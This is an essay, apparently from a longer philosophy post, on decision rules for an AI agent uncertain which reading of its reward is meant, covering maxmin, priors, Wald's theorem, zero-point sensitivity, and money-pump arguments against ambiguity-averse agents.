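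But the designer can hedge in a way a single agent can't, by choosing X in 50 towns and Y in the other 50. This gives a total of 300 on either reading, while choosing D everywhere gives 200. The objection to this plan is that it is certain to harm 50 towns, though we don't know which 50. This objection is about fairness, and a designer could accept it without being averse to ambiguity.

People who choose for others could also adopt those people's attitudes. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks whether they must do this, must use some particular attitude to risk, or may use any rational one. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán apply the same question to AI in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). They find deference most plausible when the AI represents its user, for example by sending emails in the user's name. They think it is unclear which view is right when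 the AI is merely a tool. Even human professionals don't always defer. A doctor, for example, needn't order every test an anxious patient wants.

Deferring to users' attitudes toward ambiguity gives little support to the maxmin rule. Some users are averse to ambiguity and others aren't, so an agent that copied its user would often not follow maxmin. Deferring to people about the reward itself would mean asking them whether they want smiles or happiness.

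Thoma also considers the liberal ideal that companies and governments should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. A designer could respect this ideal by letting users adjust the ethical settings of their own agents, but then each user supplies the weights, so the agent still has a prior. Individual settings won't work if one decision affects a whole town. The designer might then present maxmin as neutral because it doesn't favor any reading in advance. But a resident who would gladly risk −4 for a good chance of 10 could fairly reply that the designer has imposed D on them too.

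### The agent has to choose anyway

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong) rejects the maxmin rule. He argues that an agent can't decline to bet, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. He says it has to weigh every available action, including waiting and gathering information, and bet on the one that will serve it best.

Soares also argues that maxmin doesn't provide the caution that people want from it. In his example, two boxes each have a drawer A and a drawer B, and the player picks a drawer without knowing which box it belongs to.

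| Box | Drawer A | Average value of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | $3 | Win $2 |
| 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | $5 | Win $10 |

Most people would choose B. A player who values every dollar equally and judges each option by its worst box chooses A, because $3 is more than $2. That player almost certainly loses $1,000. The rule protects against being given the worse box but does not protect against the known odds inside it.

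Soares would put the caution into the utilities instead. If losing $1,000 is very bad, its utility should reflect that, and then a maxmin player will choose B as well. The designer can do the same with X and Y. If the harm from acting on the wrong reading counts as −10 instead of −4, X is worth 20p − 10 and Y is worth 10 − 20p, where p is the weight of the smile reading. D is still worth 2, so it is now the best act for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. If the harm counts as −100, D is best for any p between about 0.07 and 0.93.

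But changing the utilities also changes how the agent treats ordinary risks. Suppose another treatment has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of the same harm, whichever reading is correct. With the harm at −4, the treatment is worth 8.6 on both readings, so a maxmin agent prefers it to D. With the harm at −100, it is worth −1, so an expected-utility agent rejects it. A designer who wants caution only about the meaning of the reward therefore has a reason to prefer maxmin. Soares could answer that the larger penalty should apply only to harm from misreading the reward. That might work, but the designer would then be adjusting the utilities to imitate the maxmin rule.

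Soares is right that the agent must choose, but it can choose without using a probability, as a maxmin agent does. It is less clear that a maxmin agent's choice expresses a suspension of judgment. Wang describes a standard test for options that can't be compared. If neither is better, and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other, then they weren't equal. A maxmin agent values X and Y at −4 each, but prefers X if X improves by 0.01 on both readings, so it was treating them as equal.

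An agent that really suspended judgment would leave X, Y and D unranked, because none of them is better than another on both readings. It would then have no reason to choose D.

### Wald's theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result about choosing without a prior, which statisticians call a complete class theorem. An option is *admissible* if no other available option does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If there are finitely many states and acts, and the agent can randomise between acts with any odds, then every admissible option maximises expected utility for at least one prior.

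With two readings, we can see why by plotting each act as a point, with its payoff on the smile reading across and its payoff on the happiness reading upwards. X is at (10, −4) and Y is at (−4, 10). Random choices between them fill the straight line from X to Y, and a fair coin toss is the midpoint, (3, 3). For any prior, acts with the same expected utility also lie on a straight line. We find the best act by sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the last available point. An admissible point is on the outer edge, so for some slope it will be among the last points the line touches, and that slope gives the prior.

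D is at (2, 2), inside the edge, so no prior makes it the best act. Neither X nor Y alone beats D on both readings, so if the agent can't commit to a coin toss between them, the theorem is no longer a reason against choosing D.

If D is worth 4 instead, it lies outside the line between X and Y. It is then the best act when

$$14p - 4 < 4 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 - 14p < 4$$

that is, when the smile reading has a weight between about 0.43 and 0.57. A maxmin agent that chooses D at this value makes the same choice as an agent with such a prior. Soares could say that the maxmin agent has a prior after all and merely refuses to state it.

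A maxmin agent's choices in different situations may not fit any single prior. Suppose the agent separately chooses between another default worth 4 and an act V, which is worth 20 on the smile reading and −1 on the happiness reading. It picks the default again. An expected-utility agent would do so only if it gave the smile reading a weight below about 0.24, but the first choice required a weight between 0.43 and 0.57.

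This kind of inconsistency can leave the agent worse off on both readings. If payoffs add across the two choices, taking the default twice gives a total of 8 on each reading, while Y and V together give 16 on the smile reading and 9 on the happiness reading. A maxmin agent that considered the two choices together would have picked Y and V, because their worst case of 9 is better than 8. If the agent has no prior, the designer therefore has to decide which choices it should evaluate together. An expected-utility agent with a fixed prior doesn't have this difficulty when payoffs add, because the best act in each choice is also part of the best combination.

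### Where each reward puts its zero

Maxmin compares numbers from different reward functions, so its choice can depend on where each function's zero is set. Suppose the happiness reading also includes the misery of people in another country, whom none of the three acts can help. This lowers every payoff on that reading by 10.

| Act | Smile reading | Happiness reading, lowered by 10 | Worst case |
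|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −14 | −14 |
| Y | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 2 | −8 | −8 |

On the happiness reading, Y is still best, D second and X worst, by the same margins. But the maxmin agent now chooses Y rather than D. If we raise the happiness payoffs by 10 instead, it chooses X, which leaves people miserable but with fixed smiles. Misery that the agent can't affect shouldn't determine which treatment it gives.

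The training data may not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. If training gave the agent numerical scores, both readings have to match those scores, but only in the situations that training covered. Engineers also often train reward functions on human comparisons between pairs of answers, and adding a constant to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged.

The shift doesn't change the choice of an agent with a fixed prior, because it lowers the expected utility of every act by the same amount. It also doesn't change the choice of an agent that uses *minimax regret*. Such an agent compares each act with the best available act on each reading and picks the act with the smallest maximum shortfall. X falls short by 14 if the happiness reading is right, Y falls short by 14 if the smile reading is right, and D falls short by 8 on either, so the agent chooses D with or without the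 shift.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the agent doesn't want can change its choice. Suppose we add an act Z, worth 30 on the smile reading and −40 on the happiness reading. Z raises the best smile payoff to 30, so the maximum regrets become 20 for X, 34 for Y, 28 for D and 50 for Z, and the agent switches from D to X. Nehring defends some dependence on the menu, but here it leads the agent to give up caution because a reckless option was added.

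The units of each reward matter too. In the video example, maxmin put almost all the effort into helping people because one video counted as much as one happy person. If the designer counts the videos in thousands, maxmin splits the effort equally. The logarithmic mix gives an equal split in either case, because changing the unit only adds a constant to the logarithm. But it works only with positive rewards, and it depends on where each reward's zero is set. If we add 5 to every payoff of X, Y and D to make them positive, it favors D, but if we add 30, it favors X and Y.

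| Rule | Can adding a constant to one reward change the choice? | Can changing the units of one reward change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a fixed prior | No | Yes |
| Maxmin | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes |
| Logarithmic mix | Yes | No |

The designer could set the zero point by measuring every payoff relative to the default. D is then worth 0 on both readings, X is worth 8 and −6, and Y is worth −6 and 8, regardless of how much unavoidable misery is included in either reading. Maxmin again chooses D, and it will choose another act only if that act is better than D on every reading. This is probably the most sensible solution, but it favors whatever the designer calls the default. If the default is to let an existing treatment continue, the agent will keep that treatment over any alternative that is worse on even one reading.

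### What refusing a prior leaves undecided

A designer who declines to name a prior avoids claiming to know which reading of the reward is more likely when the training data can't show it. The agent's choice also doesn't then depend on whether someone has counted happiness as one reading or two.

A designer who declines to put probabilities on reward extensions still imposes choices on other people by deciding which readings are candidates, where their zeros lie, what units they use and what counts as the default. Lowering the happiness payoffs by 10 leads the agent to Y, just as a prior that favored the happiness reading would, but outsiders would find the change harder to spot. People affected by an agent that gives the smile reading a weight of 70% can see the number and object to it. Someone who can add candidates to the list may have even more influence than someone who sets a prior,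 since a single new reading can change the worst case.

Lack of evidence is a better reason to refuse a prior than the wish not to impose one, but it supports only the refusal to rank X and Y. To justify D, the designer also has to argue that harm from a mistaken reading matters more than a missed benefit, and that the agent should guard against that harm even where it would accept a known risk of it. This is a judgment about how the agent should behave, and a designer who treats the candidate set as a constraint rather than a belief can make it openly, without claiming that the agent's ignorance requires it.

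## Testing the agent for money pumps

An ambiguity-averse agent can make a series of choices that each look sensible but together leave it worse off. A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. Elga and Gustafsson argue that practically any agent that cares about ambiguity will accept such a series of offers.

### News that is bad either way

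Four tickets each pay $100, one if a fair coin lands heads, one if it lands tails, one if a new medical procedure works and one if it fails. The procedure's chance of working is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and neither the coin nor the procedure affects the other. A maxmin agent that counts every dollar equally values the coin tickets at $50 each and the procedure tickets at $30 each.

Now suppose that someone who knows both results offers to tell the agent only whether they match. They match if the coin lands heads and the procedure works, or if the coin lands tails and the procedure fails. Let p be the procedure's chance of working. The chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the agent updates every candidate by Bayes' rule and hears that the results match, it gives heads a probability of

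$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12} = p$$

If the agent hears that they differ, its probability for heads is 1 − p. Both p and 1 − p range from 30% to 70%, so the value of the heads ticket falls from $50 to $30 whichever answer the agent hears. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation".

This can't happen to an expected-utility agent. If it thinks the procedure has a 60% chance of working, the value of its heads ticket rises from $50 to $60 when the results match and falls to $40 when they differ. Matching and differing are equally likely, so the average value is still $50.

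The drop in value by itself costs the agent no money. If the agent holds its ticket until the payout, it gets the same amount whether or not it heard the answer. The loss comes when the agent has a choice to make after hearing the answer.

Suppose the agent holds a heads ticket that carries a $1 fee. It can pay another $15 now to keep the ticket for good. If it doesn't pay, it will hear whether the results match, and can then swap the ticket and its fee for a ticket with no fee that pays if the procedure works. Whichever answer it hears, the heads ticket will be worth $29 and the ticket on the procedure $30, so the agent will swap.

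An agent that looks ahead can foresee this. If it refuses to pay the $15, it will end up with the ticket on the procedure, which it now values at $30. If it pays, it will have a heads ticket less $16, worth $34, so it pays. But it could have listened to the answer, declined the swap and kept both its ticket and the $15. The same happens with any charge below $19.

### Why another updating rule doesn't help

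Elga and Gustafsson's proof shows that many other ways of updating the agent's candidates lead to the same problem, because the proof doesn't assume any particular rule, or even that the agent uses probabilities.

Elga and Gustafsson assume only that there are two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, and two propositions, one more ambiguous than the other. With these outcomes as the prizes, an ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on the less ambiguous proposition than on the more ambiguous one, and would also rather bet against the less ambiguous proposition than against the more ambiguous one. An agent with the opposite preferences seeks ambiguity. The proof covers both kinds of agent, which Elga and Gustafsson call ambiguity-sensitive.

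They also assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that they stay so when the agent learns something. Preferences are complete if the agent can rank any two acts or call them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. The agent's preferences over outcomes must not change along the way, and it must know all this about itself.

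The most important assumption is called *Learning Elimination*. Once the agent has learned that something is true, its preference between two acts depends only on what those acts yield in the states that are still possible. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and a player comparing two tickets learns that the number was either 5 or 18. Only what the tickets pay on 5 and on 18 should then matter to the player.

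This demand is similar to the sure-thing principle but weaker. The sure-thing principle restricts what the agent prefers before it has learned anything. A player at Ellsberg's urn can care about the payment for yellow while a yellow ball is possible and stop caring once someone rules yellow out. Elga and Gustafsson need the distinction because many defenders of ambiguity aversion think Ellsberg's urns refute the sure-thing principle, so an argument that relied on the principle wouldn't persuade them.

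The four tickets show how the proof works:

| Ticket | Match: heads, works | Match: tails, fails | Differ: heads, fails | Differ: tails, works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Works | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tails | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fails | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the results match, the heads ticket pays exactly when the "works" ticket does, so an agent told that they match must be indifferent between the two tickets. It must also be indifferent between tails and "fails". If the results differ, heads pays exactly when "fails" does, and tails pays exactly when "works" does. So an agent that prefers heads to "works" after hearing that the results differ must also prefer "fails" to tails.

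Before any news, the agent prefers heads to "works" and tails to "fails". If it learns that the results match, it will be indifferent between the tickets in each pair. Suppose that if it learned that they differ, it would find "works" at least as good as heads. Then it would find "works" at least as good after either answer, although it prefers heads now. Suppose instead that it would still prefer heads if the results differ. Then it would also prefer "fails" to tails, because in that case heads and "fails" win together, as do tails and "works". It would therefore find "fails" at least as good as tails after either answer, although it prefers tails now. So the agent knows that, for at least one pair of tickets, its present preference won't survive either answer.

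The proof also requires that the agent doesn't treat either answer as negligible, and its preferences guarantee this. If it ignored the possibility that the results differ, it would have to value tails and "fails" equally, which it doesn't. If it ignored the possibility that they match, it would have to value heads the same as "fails" and "works" the same as tails. Since it prefers heads to "works", it would then have to prefer "fails" to tails, which it doesn't.

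The result is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent hears that the results differ and drops every candidate except the one that gives the procedure a 30% chance of working. Its heads ticket is now worth $70 and its "works" ticket $30, so it ranks these two as it did before. But its "fails" ticket is now worth $70 and its tails ticket $30, so it now prefers "fails" to tails, reversing its earlier preference.

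### From a reversal to a loss

Let A be the act that the agent prefers now, B the act it will find at least as good after either answer, and E the news. In symbols,

$$A \succ B,\qquad B \succeq_{E} A,\qquad B \succeq_{\text{not }E} A$$

where a subscript marks what the agent has learned. To turn this reversal into a loss, Elga and Gustafsson use "soured" acts. A soured version of A is just like A except for a small, certain penalty. They assume that the agent always prefers an act to its soured version, and that if it prefers A to B, some penalty is small enough that it still prefers the soured A to B.

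Write A⁻ for A with a small penalty and A⁻⁻ for A with a slightly larger one, both still better than B before the news. The agent starts with A⁻ and faces these choices:

| When | The agent can accept | Or it can decline and |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | A⁻⁻ in place of A⁻ | wait for the news |
| After learning E | B in place of A⁻ | keep A⁻ |
| After learning not-E | B in place of A⁻ | keep A⁻ |

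If the agent waits, it will take B after either answer, because it will then find B at least as good as A and A better than A⁻. At the start, it prefers A⁻⁻ to B, so it accepts A⁻⁻, although it would have had A⁻ if it had declined every offer. In the ticket example, A⁻ is the heads ticket with its $1 fee, and A⁻⁻ is the same ticket after the agent has paid another $15. Without the $1 fee, the agent would be indifferent after the news, and nobody could predict its choice.

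Philosophers have attacked arguments of this type for assuming that an agent expects to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson don't need that assumption. They suppose that waiting is rational, in which case the choices after it will be rational too, and derive a contradiction.

An agent that doesn't look ahead also loses money, in a different order. It starts with a "works" ticket and $15, which it values together at $45. It trades both for a heads ticket with a $1 fee, which it values at $49. After it hears whether the results match, it values the heads ticket at $29, so it accepts a plain "works" ticket instead. It then has its original ticket back but has lost the $15.

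The argument doesn't apply to an agent that avoids ambiguity only to break exact ties, because such an agent won't pay even a cent to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson don't count this agent as ambiguity-sensitive, since some expected-utility agents behave in the same way. A maxmin agent is clearly not of this kind. The LessWrong post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* claims that nobody can pump the ambiguity-averse agent it defends, but that agent values a bet partly by how a coin could have landed, which Learning Elimination forbids.

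### A pump that needs no evidence about the reward

Running the pump with tickets requires someone who knows whether the procedure works. If an agent is unsure how to extend its reward, nobody may be able to tell whether the smile reading or the happiness reading is right, but a coin is enough to pump this agent.

In the earlier choice, a binding coin toss between treatments X and Y is worth 3 on either reading, so a maxmin agent prefers it to the default D, which is worth 2. But if the agent can cancel the toss after seeing the result, it will. Once the coin has picked X, the worst case is −4, so the agent prefers D. The same happens if the coin picks Y.

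An agent that foresees that an unlocked toss will end in D, worth 2, will pay anything less than 1 for a lock that makes it carry out the result. If the lock costs 0.5, the agent ends up with an expected 2.5 on either reading, when it could have had 3 by tossing the coin and following the result. Nobody learns anything about the true reward from this loss, because the coin carries no information about what the designer wanted.

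A commenter on LessWrong described a similar case with small bets. A strange coin has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the strange coin lands heads, and another has the same cost and payout for tails. A maxmin agent values each bet at 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents and refuses both. If a separate fair coin will decide which bet the agent gets, the expected gain is 5 cents whatever the strange coin's odds, so the agent accepts. But if it sees how the fair coin landed before it has to commit, it refuses whichever bet it is offered. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents to avoid seeing the fair coin before committing.

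In the treatment example, the designer adopted the maxmin rule so that the agent would fall back on D when its training left the goal unclear. But the agent pays to remove that option, and half the time it then locks itself into X, which does harm if the happiness reading is right. A designer who wanted a cautious machine would probably mind that far more than the loss of 0.5.

The agent avoids only information that leaves the ambiguity in place and makes something the agent had settled depend on that ambiguity. If a human can tell it which reading is correct, it will choose the right treatment and get 10 in either case, so it would give up almost 8 to hear the answer rather than take D.

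### Two earlier results

Economists and philosophers had suspected for decades that ambiguity aversion causes trouble over time, but their proofs applied to narrower groups of agents.

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, compared theories that drop the independence axiom, as maxmin does, with theories that let an agent leave some options unranked. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise his result, an agent that drops independence can make a series of choices that leaves it with a lottery it initially considered worse than something it could have guaranteed. Seidenfeld assumed that the agent chooses among lotteries with externally fixed probabilities and that it reasons backward from the end of the whole decision tree, including parts it could reach only by mistake.

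His argument also drew criticism. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, concludes that the argument depends on how we model an agent's future choice between branches it is indifferent between, and that it is much more persuasive than others had thought. Elga and Gustafsson largely avoid this dispute because their small penalties give the agent a strict preference at every choice the pump relies on.

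Their argument doesn't cover an agent that leaves X, Y and D unranked because none is better on both readings. Gustafsson argues elsewhere that agents with incomplete preferences are also vulnerable to money pumps. If he is right, a designer can't avoid the problem by leaving the agent's options unranked.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, showed that such an agent must have a single probability distribution if it also satisfies a modified version of Savage's axioms that omits the sure-thing principle. So an ambiguity-averse agent that satisfies those axioms will sometimes abandon the plan it judged best.

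Abandoning a plan doesn't by itself cause a loss, so Elga and Gustafsson add offers that lead the agent to lose by doing so. They also don't assume another of Savage's axioms, that the size of the prize can't affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. They need the agent's preferences to show ambiguity aversion for only one pair of prizes.

According to a related "folk theorem" of decision theory, which Lapied and Toquebeuf mention, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the sure-thing principle. Consequentialism here means roughly that an agent should ignore whatever can no longer happen when making a choice. An agent that violates the sure-thing principle must therefore violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism, and the agents in the pumps above violate dynamic consistency.

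### Whether a pumped agent is irrational

Ellsberg claimed in 1961 that his ambiguity-averse subjects weren't "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson reply that under very general conditions such subjects are. They conclude that ambiguity sensitivity is irrational *if* being open to money pumps is a mark of irrationality, and they admit in a footnote that the step from money pumps to irrationality needs more work.

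Part of the work is to show that agents without ambiguity aversion can avoid such pumps. If every agent were exploitable, being exploitable wouldn't count against any one kind. For a finite series of offers, it isn't hard to show this for an agent that has one prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and keeps the same utilities. The value it gives an act now is the average of the values it expects to give it after the news:

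$$EU(B)-EU(A)=P(E)\,\big[EU_E(B)-EU_E(A)\big]+P(\text{not }E)\,\big[EU_{\text{not }E}(B)-EU_{\text{not }E}(A)\big]$$

If B is at least as good as A after either answer, both brackets are zero or more, so B is at least as good now and there is no reversal to exploit. More generally, the plan such an agent likes best at the start remains the best at each later step. The agent won't choose a plan that leaves it worse off than another available plan in every state it thinks possible.

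Critics have used infinite series of offers to argue that money pumps prove too much, since such series seem to exploit expected-utility agents as well. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers that these agents avoid exploitation even then, as long as they use foresight. Foresight doesn't protect a maxmin agent, which pays the $15 in the ticket example because it looks ahead.

The missing theorem is therefore a larger gap for machines than for ideal agents, where it isn't serious. A neural network trained to maximise expected utility is unlikely to update exactly by Bayes' rule, and a clever opponent could probably find a money pump for it too. A designer choosing between two imperfect machines needs to know how much each would lose and how often, which the theorem doesn't establish.

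These trades look contrived, and a sensible agent might refuse to trade with strangers who tell it whether a coin matches a medical result. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares distinguishes bets offered by con artists, which the agent can turn down because the con artist probably knows something it doesn't, from bets it can't avoid because they arise whenever it has to act.

A money pump can arise in ordinary work without anyone designing it. Suppose an agent uses a test that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. Acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth 0, and referring the case to a human is worth 0.85 for certain. The agent therefore acts on the test. Then someone adds a free second test whose accuracy could be anything from 30% to 70%. Assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each test is equally accurate whichever answer is right,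 and the tests make their mistakes independently.

If u is the accuracy of the second test and the two tests agree, the chance that the first is right is

$$\frac{0.9\,u}{0.9\,u + 0.1\,(1-u)}$$

which is lowest, at about 0.79, when u is 0.3. If they disagree, we replace u with 1 − u, and the lowest value is again 0.79, now when u is 0.7. So after either result the agent refers the case to a human and gets 0.85, when ignoring the second test would have given it 0.9. If it looks ahead, it will pay up to 0.05 a case to have the second test switched off. Nobody is trying to exploit this agent, and a rule against trading with strangers wouldn't help it.

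How often this happens depends on the agent's work. The agent has to be fairly sure of something, learn that it is tied to something ambiguous, and then have an alternative whose value lies between the old worst case and the new one. If referral were worth only 0.7, the agent would act on the first test with or without the second, so the extra information would do no harm.

Steele notes that some philosophers deny that sure losses of this kind matter. A machine doesn't mind being poorer, and each choice it makes under maxmin is defensible. When it bought the lock for 0.5, it correctly predicted that without the lock it would cancel the toss and get 2, so 3 was not an available outcome.

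But the designer has more reason to object than the agent does. Choosing D over Y can be good insurance, because D is better if the smile reading is right. Paying for the lock is 0.5 worse under both readings than tossing the coin and carrying out the result, so it insures against neither, and a designer who is averse to ambiguity should dislike it as much as one who isn't.

This loss should be weighed against other faults. An agent that is certain of the smile reading has a single prior, so it is immune to these pumps. But if the designer meant happiness, that agent gets −4 from X, while the agent that paid for the lock has an expected 2.5. Most designers would prefer an agent that wastes 0.5 on a lock to a consistent one that makes people miserable.

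But that comparison doesn't excuse the waste, because a designer can often remove it by programming the machine to obey the toss. The designer can then get the full 3, even if the agent as first built can't.

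## Choosing how the agent updates and plans

Making the agent obey a coin toss stops it from wasting money on a lock, but this fixes only one case. The agent also needs a general rule for planning ahead and for revising its candidate set when it learns something. Economists have proposed several such rules, all of which have drawbacks.

Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that no theory can fully deliver more than two of the three properties a theorist would like an agent to have. Ideally, the agent would be free to respond to ambiguity in any way, dynamically consistent, and consequentialist, meaning that its choices depend only on what can still happen. A theory can also weaken these properties and keep part of each. Siniscalchi was replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who argue that ambiguity-averse agents behave absurdly over time, whichever of the three they give up.

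### Ignoring or foreseeing later choices

Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 10. A bet on "red or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance of winning, so a maxmin agent values it at 6.67. A bet on "black or yellow" has a chance that could be as low as one-third, so the agent values it at 3.33.

Now suppose that a yellow ball pays 10 regardless of the agent's choice, and the agent chooses between red and black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. At the start, it plans to choose red. But if it hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates every candidate by Bayes' rule, its probability for black ranges from one third to one. The worst-case value is now 3.33 for black and 0 for red, so the agent chooses black.

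A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will change its choice. Suppose it can have the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee to choose its colour after the news. It pays because it intends to choose red, but then it chooses black, so it has paid for a bet it could have had for free. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that this isn't rational.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. If it can choose its colour either before or after hearing the news, it chooses red before, and it would pay up to 3.33 not to hear the news first. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refused to look at free data in this way should be embarrassed. People who throw away their cigarettes also restrict their later choices, but they do so because reasoning can't remove their urge to smoke, whereas an agent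 could simply replace its model of its own uncertainty.

Siniscalchi replies that the agent is buying commitment, and that this is hard to see in the urn example because the same two bets are available without the news, which makes the news useless. He changes the example so that a yellow ball no longer pays automatically. Without the news, the agent can bet on "black or yellow", worth 3.33, or on red alone, worth 0. With the news, it chooses between these two bets after learning whether the ball is yellow. An agent that could commit in advance would bet on red unless the ball was yellow, which amounts to a bet on "red or yellow" and is worth 6.67. An agent that can't commit will choose "black or yellow" whatever it learns. So the news is worth 3.33 to an agent that can commit and nothing to one that can't.

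He is right that a sophisticated agent needn't dislike information as such. But he also asks theorists to accept whatever preferences a person still has after thinking them over, and treats the demand for dynamic consistency as a matter of taste. A designer has no reason to defer in this way to the preferences of a machine that doesn't exist yet. If the designer's programming is the only reason the agent can't commit, the designer has needlessly given up 3.33.

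### Keeping to a plan

A *resolute* agent makes the best plan it can at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. Gustafsson objects in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such an agent either acts against its own preferences or has changed them, and changing them doesn't defend the original ones. This objection matters if we want to know whether the preferences are rational, but it matters less to an engineer, who can store the plan and have the machine execute it.

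A maxmin agent that plans ahead has to consider all its cases together, because which candidate prior is worst depends on what it would do in every case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that an agent with a single prior can wait, see what happens and work out its best act for that case alone, which may be exponentially simpler than finding the whole plan in advance. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible cases. With two possible acts in each, there are more than 10^300 plans, although a good algorithm wouldn't need to check them one by one.

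An agent can be more thoroughly resolute by choosing a single policy before it learns anything and never evaluating anything from a later point of view. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether such an agent would still be averse to ambiguity when offered two bets on the strange coin described earlier, which each cost 50 cents and pay $1.10. One commenter claimed that a maxmin agent that picked its strategy once, at the start, would act just like some agent with an ordinary prior, so its aversion to ambiguity would appear only if it updated.

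Another commenter replied with a case in which the agent will be offered only the heads bet, or only the tails bet, or will be split into two copies that get one bet each. The agent can calculate which of these will happen before it chooses its policy. It then refuses the bet unless it will be split, in which case the two bets hedge each other.

Both commenters are partly right. Wald's theorem, which links sensible choices to priors, supports the first commenter as long as the agent faces a single problem and can randomise. But the prior that fits the agent's choices changes with the problem. Refusing the heads bet makes sense only if the probability of heads is below about 45%, and refusing the tails bet only if it is above about 55%. So the agent is still averse to ambiguity, but an observer has to compare its choices in different problems to see this. If the agent can't randomise, the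 aversion can be visible in a single problem. In the earlier choice between treatment X, treatment Y and the default D, an agent that must name one of the three in advance picks D, which isn't the best choice under any prior.

But most machines can generate random numbers. A maxmin agent that picks its policy in advance and can randomise will toss its own coin between X and Y, which is worth 3 on either reading, and will never choose D. A designer who adopted maxmin to get D would therefore lose that caution along with the money pump.

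### Widening the candidate set

Another approach is to choose a candidate set for which Bayes' rule never upsets a plan. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published the condition for this in 2003 and called it *rectangularity*. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events E₁ to Eₙ has happened. Take one candidate's probabilities for these events, and combine them with other candidates' probabilities for what happens within each event. The set is rectangular if every such combination is already in it. If some are missing, the designer can add them, which gives what *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) defines as the rectangular hull:

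$$\Big\{\sum_{i} P_0(E_i)\,P_i(\cdot \mid E_i)\;:\;P_0, P_1, \dots, P_n \in C\Big\}$$

For the urn with 40 black balls, the set is already rectangular if the agent will learn only whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. If all 80 uncertain balls are yellow, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is one third. If all 80 are red, the chance that a ball that isn't yellow is black is also one third. A rectangular set must include the combination of these two chances, which gives black a chance of 1/9. Other combinations raise it as high as 1, so an agent using the rectangular set must act as though it didn't know how many black balls there are, even though it does.

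This agent keeps to its plans. It values "black or yellow" at 3.33 and "red or yellow" at 0, so from the start it intends to choose black, and it still does so after the news. But it prefers an unknown chance to a known two-thirds chance, the opposite of what people do at Ellsberg's urn.

The hull has a more attractive effect on the coin toss between X and Y. It adds candidates on which the coin is tied to what the designer meant, including one where the happiness reading is right if the coin lands heads and the smile reading is right if it lands tails. On that candidate, "X on heads, Y on tails" is worth −4 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent takes D at once and never wants a lock. It would be silly to believe that the coin is tied to the designer's meaning, but allowing for it makes some sense as a constraint, because it stops the agent from acting now by relying on a hedge that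 will be gone once the coin has landed.

It also stops the money pump with the four tickets. If the agent uses the hull for news of whether the coin and the medical procedure match, it values the coin ticket at $30 instead of $50 from the beginning, so its preferences can't be exploited this way. But a set that is rectangular for one kind of news may not be rectangular for another, and an agent that designs its own experiments or hears something unexpected loses the protection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should specify what to do with any information, including information that causes problems for the theory.

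They include a "recursive" model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji in this group. Recursive models value an option by working backwards from the values the agent will give it later, so the agent's plans and later choices agree by construction. Mukerji has a good case when he appeals to the newer models on plan reversals, because a recursive agent avoids them. His reply to the complaint about information is weaker, because plans and choices are only sure to agree for the sequence of news that the modeller wrote down. He also thinks the critics are too dismissive of what ambiguity can explain about the economy.

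Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) begin *Rejoinder* by crediting Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in economics, since Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. This concession is about where priors come from, and it doesn't help an ambiguity-averse agent decide how to update.

### Changing the beliefs to fit the plan

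Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping the agent to its plan by discarding troublesome candidates. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent's beliefs then depend on more than the facts, and that the agent has no independent reason to distort them. They illustrate the rule with an agent that is sensitive to sunk costs, meaning money already spent.

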